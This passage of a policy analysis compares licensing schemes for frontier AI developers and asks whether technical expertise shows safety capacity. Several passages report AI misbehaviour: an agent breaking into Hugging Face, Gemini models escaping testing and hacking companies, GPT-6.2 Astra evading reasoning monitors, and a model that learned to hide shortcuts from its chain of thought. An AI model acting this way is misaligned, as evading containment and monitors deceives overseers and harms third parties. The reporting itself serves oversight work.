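|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an auditor every year; file a disclosure statement; report regularly on risks from internal use |
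| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess safety continuously, with a report at least every six months |

As in Illinois, a large developer could not legally operate without a current disclosure statement, which covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The federal penalty would be $10,000 a day.

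The risk framework requires more thought, because the developer must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it chooses whether to release the model or use it internally, how it protects the weights, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. The developer does not need approval for the framework before it starts training.

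In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company that follows a weak framework could get a good report. In the continuous assessment, the verification organisation judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

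This assessment is closer to a test of safety capacity than anything in the state laws, but it would apply only to the largest companies while they were operating, not before they started. If the verification organisation recommended a correction, the developer would have 14 days to say what it had done or intended to do. The bill's section on verification penalises a company that withholds access or misreports its response, but sets no separate penalty for rejecting the correction. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

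The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The next day Trahan outlined revisions that would preserve stronger state laws and fill the gap in enforcement by letting federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that the revised text had not appeared. If the bill has not passed by the time the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

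### Other federal drafts

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a bill in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises its main duties. Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of very serious harm.

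A group of senators is negotiating another bill, which would legally require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described these terms in September, when the negotiators had not published a text. Under these terms, developers would be judged on their models and conduct, and would not have to pass an entry test.

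At the federal level, developers still work mostly under voluntary promises. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

### What the revenue thresholds do

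Under the state laws, a developer that earns more than $500 million has extra duties, so one that earns less can train the same model with fewer obligations. This threshold differs from Ofgem's financial test, which requires suppliers to show they have enough money before they can trade.

Revenue is also a poor measure of financial health, since a company can take in $500 million and lose more than that. None of the three state laws requires a minimum amount of cash or capital, and neither do the FRONTIER Act's duties for each tier. Legislators use revenue to spare small companies the cost of compliance, and it works reasonably well for that purpose because officials can check it easily and companies cannot readily disguise it.

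Revenue thresholds have serious gaps as a guide to danger. Suppose a new laboratory raises several billion dollars from investors and spends $3 billion training a frontier model before it has anything to sell. It would fall below the revenue thresholds in California and Illinois. It would also avoid the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act, which apply only to companies that exceed both the revenue and the spending figures. It would have to report incidents and publish a report if it released the model, but it would not need a risk framework or an auditor.

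Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, the basis for its draft bill, avoids this problem. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the earlier version of the FRONTIER Act relied on annual revenue of $500 million. The tiers in the new bill take account of spending only for companies that also have revenue.

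The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill on emergency shutdowns, shows how a revenue test can miss models used only internally. It covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began during an internal test with an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill would probably not have covered this incident because of its revenue test.

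The FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. This makes sense if the main worry is that the law will come to cover ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper. But if better methods let a small company build a dangerous model with less computation, only Congress could bring that company under the law.

### Who has to prove expertise

The US laws and bills are much stricter about the expertise of the people who check developers. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that, of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires third-party audits. Virginia has told officials to study whether independent verification organisations would work, but imposes no duties yet.

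Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's annual auditor would need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but payment could not depend on the audit's result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other.

For verification organisations the bill creates a real competence-based licence. An applicant must submit a plan to the Under Secretary that explains:

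- which tests, measurements and methods it will use to assess developers
- how it will recommend corrections and check that developers make them
- how it will keep its methods up to date
- which subcontractors it will use
- what technical qualifications its staff and subcontractors have

The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on the decision. The organisation must disclose its funding sources to reveal conflicts of interest, not to prove that it can stay in business.

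The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the organisation verified turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. Obsolete methods are also grounds for revocation. In return, a licensed organisation would have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

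Regulators have good reasons to test auditors' competence. Frontier developers have already shown that they can build advanced models, while the firms that audit them have little record to judge. A developer that pays its own auditor may also prefer a lenient or inexperienced one, and a minimum standard limits that choice. But if an expert auditor finds that a company has too few safety researchers or that its executives ignore warnings, the auditor can only report the problem and can't supply the researchers or overrule the executives.

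There may also be too few qualified organisations. The duty to hire one would not begin until at least a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first organisation with capacity to take on work. The bill also requires an annual government report on whether the market can meet demand. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight becomes more difficult as models become more powerful. A verification organisation would also have to weigh a model's expected benefits against its risks, which requires judgements about economics and values that no technical qualification covers.

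### The European code of practice

In Europe the developer's own expertise gets more attention. Companies can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to developers of models that pose systemic risk.

Signatories promise to make clear who is responsible for managing systemic risks, from the board down to the teams that do the work. They must give those people suitable resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. They also promise to promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can question decisions about risk and report concerns without fear of retaliation. Teams that evaluate models need technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are studying.

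The code tests whether the people who manage risk have enough resources to do their work. This is much closer to safety capacity than Ofgem's test of whether a supplier has enough money to stay in business. A very rich company could fail the code's test by giving its safety team too little computing power.

But the code does not require developers to pass a test or get a licence before releasing a model. A developer has to notify the European Commission about its model and send documents on how it manages the risks. It can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

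### China's telecoms licence and AI filing

China already requires some AI companies to show that they have money and qualified staff. Its Telecommunications Regulations of 2000 require companies that offer "value-added" telecoms services, which include commercial information services on the internet, to have funds and professional personnel suited to their business. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to obtain any licence that other laws require. A company that charges the public for an online chatbot will therefore generally need a telecoms licence.

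This is a competence-based licence, but it covers running an online service, not training a model. A developer that used a powerful model only internally would not need one. The financial requirement is also small by the standards of frontier AI. A company that operates nationwide needs registered capital of 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million), the same as an ordinary commercial website.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, a different regulator, runs a separate security filing process for generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public. The provider assesses the security of its service and files information about its algorithms. Under the accompanying technical standard, it checks samples of its training data and tests the model's answers for prohibited content, including political content. Officials can delay a launch by not accepting the filing, so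 in practice the process resembles product approval. A Chinese chatbot company may therefore have to pass both a test of its staff and funds and a test of its model, but neither was designed to assess whether the company could control a dangerous frontier system.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it mainly tests | Developer's expertise | Developer's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's proposal | Model | Not tested | Not tested |
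| Anderljung and colleagues, development licence | Security and risk practices | Only through those practices | Not tested; subsidies possible |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Safety programmes | Only through those programmes | Not tested |
| Warren–Graham licence | Conduct of large platforms | Not tested | Size decides who needs a licence |
| ControlAI, training licence | Written risk plan | Only through the plan | Not tested |
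| *Certified Safe* | Model, safeguards and security | Partly, through capability forecasts | Not tested |
| Sharma's proposal | Individual engineers | Tested | Not tested |
| Jayapal's charter | Company governance and high-risk systems | Safety specialist on the board | No test reported |
| California and New York laws | Published documents and incident reports | Not tested | Revenue decides who has the main duties |
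| Illinois law | Documents, incident reports and audits | Tested in auditors only | Revenue decides who has the main duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Documents, audits and, for the largest companies, adequacy of safeguards | Tested in auditors and verification organisations | Revenue and spending decide who has the main duties |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Safety plans, model tests and outside reviews | Reviewed by registered evaluators | Revenue or spending decides who has duties |
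| EU code of practice | Risk management, resources and culture | Required of evaluation teams, with no entry test | Enough for risk work, with no entry test |
| China's telecoms licence | Company that runs an online service | Suitable professional staff | Suitable funds and minimum capital |
| China's generative AI filing | Model's answers and training data | Not tested | Not tested |

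## How utilities and frontier AI development differ

Ofgem can judge a would-be energy supplier from two years of forecasts and a list of managers because it knows what suppliers do and how they fail. A regulator of frontier AI developers would start with much less of this knowledge. The table compares the two industries on six features that help a competence test work.

| Feature | Energy companies in Britain | Frontier developers in 2026 |
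|---|---|---|
| Stable activity | Suppliers buy energy, manage price risk and bill customers, as they have for decades | Training methods and uses can change within months |
| Agreed good practice | Industry codes and detailed licence rules | Few common standards for testing severe risks |
| Outcomes that appear soon | Losses, billing errors and complaints show up within months | Severe harms are rare and may follow long after release |
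| Assets in one place | Cables, pipes and customers stay in the country | Data centres stay put, but model weights are files |
| Local harm | Customers in the same country bear most of the cost | Harm can reach people anywhere |
| Past operators | Dozens of suppliers, including 29 that failed in 2021–22 | A handful of companies with a few years of history |

### Work that keeps changing

A new energy supplier plans to do what many others have done. Wholesale prices can change unexpectedly, as they did in 2021, but the company still has to buy energy, hedge and send out bills, so a manager's experience from ten years ago remains useful. Frontier AI methods, by contrast, can change within a single licence period. In 2024 many people expected OpenAI's next leading model to be a much larger GPT-4. As Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, the company instead released o1 that September, a model trained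 to reason at length before answering. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, and by mid-2025 nearly every other frontier company had copied the approach. A regulator that examined OpenAI's staff and testing plans in the summer of 2024 would have judged them against a method that was about to change.

The companies grow almost as fast as their methods change. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A safety team that was large enough in 2023 could be far too small three years later. Ofgem can reassess a growing energy supplier when it reaches set numbers of customers, but an AI regulator has no comparable thresholds because nobody knows how many safety researchers a developer of a given size needs.

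A more basic difficulty, Guha and colleagues argue, is that a general-purpose model has no particular task. Safety officials can crash-test cars in collisions that resemble real accidents because they know what a car is for. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know all its uses when training ends, so a regulator would have to set standards for a product that nobody engineered for a specific job.

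This objection is strong against any general pass mark for reliability, but weaker against a licence that concentrates on a short list of severe harms. Officials can check whether a model helps people make a nerve agent without first listing everything else people might do with it. They would still have trouble with harms that depend on how customers combine the model with other software.

Updates to a released model create another problem because they can alter its behaviour or expose it to new attacks. Guha and colleagues ask how large an update must be before the developer has to reapply for a licence. Developers would delay useful repairs if every small change required a new application, but if few changes did, the model in use could soon differ greatly from the one officials approved.

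The FDA already faces this question with medical devices that use AI, of which it had approved 950 by August 2024. It has begun to accept plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes that the original approval will cover. These plans allow limited updates but do not let the manufacturer move the device to a new setting or a new group of patients. That boundary makes sense for a device with one medical purpose, but it would be much harder to draw for a model that the same customer uses for both legal research and programming.

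A regulator would therefore learn more from how a developer detects changes in its models and retests them than from how well its staff know current techniques.

### Few standards and little feedback

Energy regulators know fairly well what a careful supplier does, partly because many careless ones have failed. Ofgem learned from the failures of 2021–22 which weaknesses its new financial rules had to address.

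Drug regulators have similar advantages. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the example of liver damage. Researchers know that many drugs strain the liver, they can measure the damage, and they can run trials with enough patients to estimate how often it occurs. Carpenter and Ezell found no equivalent for frontier AI, where developers had few common evaluation standards and no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Experts can describe some dangers but cannot assign them a probability, and there may be others that nobody has thought of.

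Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Ofgem made much the same mistake about wholesale energy prices. The financial regulators and Ofgem could correct their tests afterwards, and the damage, though great, was limited. An AI regulator might discover a missing scenario only through the kind of disaster that the licence was meant to prevent.

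The European code of practice has since given developers some common duties for managing risk. These duties help a regulator see whether a company follows the same practices as its peers, but they provide much weaker evidence that those practices work, because few severe incidents have tested them.

Nor does a clean record settle much. Suppose a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe, and that every release carried the same independent risk, *p*. The probability of such a record is:

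(1 − *p*)²⁰

If *p* were 14%, the developer would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 20 releases safely. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only risks above 14% per release, which is far more than any regulator would accept. An energy supplier, by contrast, may send thousands of bills a month, so a regulator can soon tell whether they are accurate.

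An energy regulator can base its entry test on practices that distinguished utilities that survived from those that failed. An AI regulator would have to choose most of its criteria from theory, near misses and the experience of other industries, and should expect some of them to prove wrong.

### Fixed data centres and portable models

Energy networks and suppliers cannot move their cables or customers abroad, and the people who pay when a supplier fails are also in Britain. Ofgem therefore has power over the companies whose failures would hurt the customers it protects.

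Frontier developers also depend on data centres, which are hard to move. OpenAI could use 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so the licensed company would often not own the buildings. The more important difference is that a developer's most dangerous asset is a set of files. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, contrasts model weights with the materials for a nuclear weapon. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant and count the uranium, but someone can copy a model's weights in seconds and send them across the world without leaving any physical trace.

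Koonin adds that a person with a credit card and a cloud account can train a capable system, and that outsiders could not tell the work from weather forecasting. This is plausible for modest models but much less so at the frontier, because training runs there need so many chips. Carpenter and Ezell point out that cloud companies may be able to see runs of that size even if the developer does not report them. A regulator could probably find a frontier developer during training, but could still lose control of the model if the developer published the weights or someone stole them.

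Harm from a frontier AI model can reach people far from its developer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai has published, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox has users all over the world, and most live far from any authority that could license Z.ai.

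A national licence for AI developers would therefore protect many foreigners but leave the country's own citizens exposed to developers that other governments license badly or not at all. Ofgem does not face a comparable risk from reckless electricity suppliers in other countries.

### Whether developers could avoid a licence

Guha and colleagues consider AI licensing especially easy to evade because governments have little control over development abroad. They compare it with export controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Governments found software so hard to track that they began controlling the hardware instead, and some companies then altered their products to stay outside the rules. If licences made domestic models scarce or expensive, customers would also have more reason to buy from unlicensed foreign developers.

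Narayanan and Kapoor made a broader case in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that malicious developers would ignore the law. To catch them, governments would have to monitor data centres, including smaller ones in more countries as training became cheaper. Even a well-enforced licence would help for a few years at most, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling.

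Their evidence came from the technology of the time. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image recognition system to a fixed standard had fallen by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, had taken 384 Nvidia A100 chips 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. That comes to about $800,000 at the lowest hourly price they found, $1.44, and about $2.3 million at the highest, $4.10. They estimated the cost at less than $1 million, since large customers usually pay less than the hourly rate.

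Since then, frontier development has become far more expensive. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI identifies five developers with the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta. Few others can match them. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A regulator could easily identify the leading companies.

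Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about fixed levels of capability has held up much better. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In October it put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar lag in cyber capabilities of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

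Experts inside the industry have also struggled to judge how far China trails the United States. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important general benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The results suggest that a regulator should not count on a long American lead, although the benchmarks did not directly test Amodei's claim about cyber capabilities.

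Rivals can also catch up without crossing a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, more speculatively, that xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as much. Yet the two models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability, at 148 and 147, and Kimi K2.5 appeared about six months after Grok 4. A licence that applied above 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download.

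People who can download a model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists a set-up with at least 64 AI chips for it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that open models small enough for a single chip perform much worse than the leaders. A criminal without access to a data centre may therefore have to rent chips or wait longer than four months for a comparable model that runs on less hardware. The wait may still be short, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models for consumer hardware caught up with the frontier within a year.

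Customers are already willing to use foreign models. According to Tom's Hardware, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. If a licence made American models much less useful, many customers could switch to foreign ones.

On this evidence, a licence that only one country enforces would delay the general spread of a dangerous capability by months. That would give defenders some time to repair software and prepare for new attacks. The licence could also reduce dangers that arise first inside the leading companies, such as the theft of an unreleased model or an internal system escaping control. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it would not achieve lasting non-proliferation.

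Other countries might also adopt similar rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that European governments long regulated drugs less strictly than the United States. Europe later moved towards the American standard, rather than the United States loosening its rules to match Europe's. But a drug company has to seek approval in each country where it wants to sell, whereas a developer that gives away its model's weights can spread the model abroad without a sales office or approval there.

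### Licences and market concentration

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that licensing could make AI more dangerous by leaving fewer companies in control of it. If thousands of applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If many employers use the same model to screen job applicants, they may all reject the same person. A few developers would have great influence over what people can say to chatbots and over the opinions chatbots pass on. They would also gain political power, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who do not understand the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer a wide range of academics, companies and non-profits to build and examine advanced models.

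Guha and colleagues also worry about competition. They cite research that puts the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at about $1.1 billion, and warn that heavy licensing requirements for AI could shut out smaller developers or amount to a partial ban. Openly available models give criminals more freedom, but they also let independent researchers find faults that the developer missed.

Frontier AI development became concentrated without any licence. A company that cannot raise billions of dollars for chips already cannot compete there, so a licence that applied only to the largest developers would add little to the barrier. An application that cost $100 million would equal about 1% of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter, but it could ruin a start-up. The threshold for needing a licence therefore matters a great deal, as do exemptions for researchers who study models without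 building frontier ones.

A competence-based licence poses a special danger to competition because its financial test is designed to exclude poorly funded applicants. Excluding them made sense in the energy market, where their owners were risking other people's money. In AI, however, a small laboratory with modest funds might have better safety practices than a rich rival. Still, Ofgem's old "low bar" showed that admitting weak companies for the sake of competition can also cause harm.

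### Where product approval fits

In both industries, a few large companies dominate, building the infrastructure takes enormous amounts of capital, and much of the public depends on the service. The first two features make licensing easier to run, because officials can get to know a handful of companies well and a new competitor will find it hard to build at that scale unnoticed.

Governments have reason to supervise services that customers depend on, but this dependence differs between the two industries. When an energy supplier fails, another company provides its customers with the same electricity through the same wires. A business that has built its software around one AI model may find that a rival's model behaves differently and that switching takes time.

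According to Carpenter and Ezell, having a small number of identifiable firms is one of the conditions that help product approval work. They also see an advantage in drug companies making much of their profit from new products, which gives them a reason to keep the regulator's trust for the next application. This advantage could carry over to AI, because a frontier developer that releases several models a year would have a similar reason to behave well.

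In other respects frontier AI fits the approach badly:

- **The product has no clear boundary.** Customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, and it is hard to say when the result is a new product.
- **The product can be dangerous before approval.** A drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf, while a thief or the developer itself can put an unapproved model to work.
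- **The regulator may not see all the tests.** The developer controls access to its models and may leave unfavourable results out of its application.

Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish the work they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had agreed to carry out.

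Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of frontier models may not exist yet but could develop. American drug law took decades to reach its present form. The government gained the power to inspect drugs and remove them from sale in 1906, review before sale followed in the 1930s, and Congress required proof that drugs worked in 1962. Lighter rules for AI, such as incident reporting, might produce the knowledge that a stricter system needs. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that gradual learning is a poor strategy if the first serious lesson could be a catastrophe that is hard to recover from.

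### Judging the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose making the large developer the main subject of regulation. Under a law that applies to individual models, officials have to decide what counts as a new model and how to measure its training compute. They must settle, for example, whether to include the computation that produced artificial training data or a failed run that the developer restarted. Different states could give different answers. A law that covers the company can instead require regular reports on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in any of its systems, however the company divides them into models.

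A company-wide view can also reveal risks that a test of one model would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that has a very capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each might look acceptable by itself, but together they could be dangerous. They also warn against a law that applies only once a developer has found a dangerous property in a model, because it would give developers a reason not to look.

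They expect that some companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting their research among subsidiaries. But courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be obvious. If dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, they argue, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary, but they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. Because open-weight models are only months behind, this gap in their proposal is more serious now than when they wrote in 2025.

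Much of the case for regulating the firm rests on a comparison with banks, which Koonin questions. A bank can hardly escape its supervisor because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found the rules intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its weights. Moving would be slow and costly for a company with gigawatts of data centres at home and a large domestic market, but it could publish its weights quickly, and no regulator could reverse that. Koonin still sees merit in continuous supervision of domestic laboratories, provided that nobody mistakes it for control over AI worldwide.

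Judging the company rather than each model largely solves the problem of updates. A company would keep its licence when it changed a model, and the regulator could check whether it had tested the change properly.

Competence-based licensing only partly solves the problem of models without a specific task. Officials would no longer have to write a standard for every use, but they would have to decide whether the developer's own tests were good enough. To do that, they would need much of the same knowledge they now lack about which tests predict severe harm. An applicant could employ excellent evaluators, give them plenty of computing power and still get unreliable results from the best methods available.

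Licensing companies instead of models barely addresses the objection about evasion. It gives the regulator no more power over unlicensed foreign developers, and revoking a company's licence will not recover copies of model weights it has already published.

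## Whether technical expertise shows that a developer can make models safe

A frontier developer could easily demonstrate technical expertise in a licence application, since it employs well-known researchers, publishes often and sells models that few companies can match. This is evidence that it can make models safe only to the extent that building models and making them safe require the same skills. Research from 2026 suggests that the overlap is large for problems people can measure and much smaller for those they can't.

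### The evidence an applicant could file

| Evidence | What it reveals about safety capacity | What it misses | How an applicant could dress it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff qualifications | Whether anyone there has studied how models fail | Whether those people work on the most dangerous models | List famous researchers who spend little time on safety |
| Size of safety teams | Roughly how much effort goes into safety | Their computing power and authority | Count staff who filter spam or polish a chatbot's manners |
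| Published research | Ability to find and explain problems | Whether the company uses the methods itself | Publish many papers on easy problems |
| Past models | How earlier systems behaved in use | How a more capable system will behave | Leave out incidents that stayed inside the company |
| Evaluation results | How a model behaved in particular tests | Dangers that nobody tested for | Pick flattering tests and comparisons |
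| Security certificates | Whether an auditor has checked the company's security procedures | How the models themselves behave | Certify only part of the company |

Qualifications are hard to judge in such a young field. Ofgem can ask an energy supplier's managers for CVs covering at least ten years, but few AI safety researchers have worked in the field that long. The 28 people whom Chen, Wen and Kirchner recruited as experienced researchers for *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. An examiner would probably learn more by asking which faults a person has found in real models than by asking about their degrees.

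The size of a safety team is becoming less informative because AI agents now run some of the experiments. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour in usage fees for each agent and $150 an hour for each human researcher. A small team with plenty of computing power might therefore get more done than a large team without it.

Publications let outsiders check a company's reasoning, but they may not show what its permanent staff can do. That study's lead author did the work as a fellow on a four-month programme at Anthropic.

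The behavior of a developer's past models in real use is evidence of whether it can make models safe. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* mentions a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026 that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. Such an incident suggests weak containment. A clean record is weaker evidence, because a company that monitors its models poorly will find fewer incidents to report.

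Evaluation results are the most informative evidence, but they are also among the easiest to present selectively. Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and includes sections on testing by outsiders. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but often could not tell what the scores meant, and complained that Google compared Argon with one older model on some tests and a different one on others, so that Argon always won.

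A model's test score can depend as much on the software used to run it as on the model itself. When the organisation ARC Prize ran its own benchmark on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A developer advertising a model's abilities has reason to use the software that gives the highest score, but in a test for dangerous abilities it has reason to use poor software, which makes the model look harmless.

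Security certificates deal with theft and intrusion. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, an auditor checks how a company manages security within a scope that the company defines. That scope could include the customer website and leave out the cluster that stores unreleased model weights.

### The case that building skill carries over

Developers use much the same methods to make a model useful and to make it safe. Post-training can teach a model to write better code and to refuse dangerous requests. The engineers who run post-training know how rewards go wrong, how to tell a real improvement from noise, and how a fix for one fault can cause another. A safety team without these skills would depend on other people to carry out its ideas.

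Access matters too. Some faults appear first in the most capable models, and usually only the company that trained a model can study it before release. Chen and colleagues had this kind of access for one part of their work. They asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. (Alignment means making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend.)

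In about 60 hours the agent tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. An outside laboratory could not have run this experiment because Anthropic does not give outsiders its models' weights.

The leading developers also do well on several everyday measures. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than those of several other developers. According to Mowshowitz, Google's models hallucinated (confidently stated falsehoods) less than a third as often with Argon. Google also greatly improved their resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page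 or document that the model reads.

These results are a good reason to require technical expertise. A company whose staff could not run a reliable evaluation would be dangerous if it built frontier models, however careful its directors were, and a regulator should refuse it a licence. But a licence based on expertise depends on the stronger claim that a company skilled enough to build frontier models can also be expected to make them safe.

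### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave an important reason for doubt in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They combined the results of dozens of language models on standard tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single capability score for each model. They then measured how closely this score correlated with the models' results on tests that researchers had labelled as safety benchmarks. A correlation near 1 meant that more capable models almost always looked safer.

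Many of the correlations between test scores and capability were high. Scores on tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge largely reflected how capable the models were. Scores on tests of bias and power-seeking tracked capability much less closely. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models did worse because they knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

A developer could therefore submit rising scores on a truthfulness test just by training a larger model. Users would benefit from the real improvement, but the regulator would be giving the developer credit for a skill it already knew the developer had. The regulator could correct for this by comparing models of similar capability. For instance, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have the same score on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but Engadget reports hallucination rates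 of 15% for Argon and 54% for Astra. Both companies are excellent at building models, so general skill cannot explain the difference.

Greater capability can also make safety work more difficult. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's published findings on its November 2026 models. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the older model's.

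### The same training error at three developers

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it because when a model cheats, its plan often appears there first. If training penalises the model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating, or it may only learn to stop mentioning it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental finding at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts it discussed would have reported a large improvement in safety.

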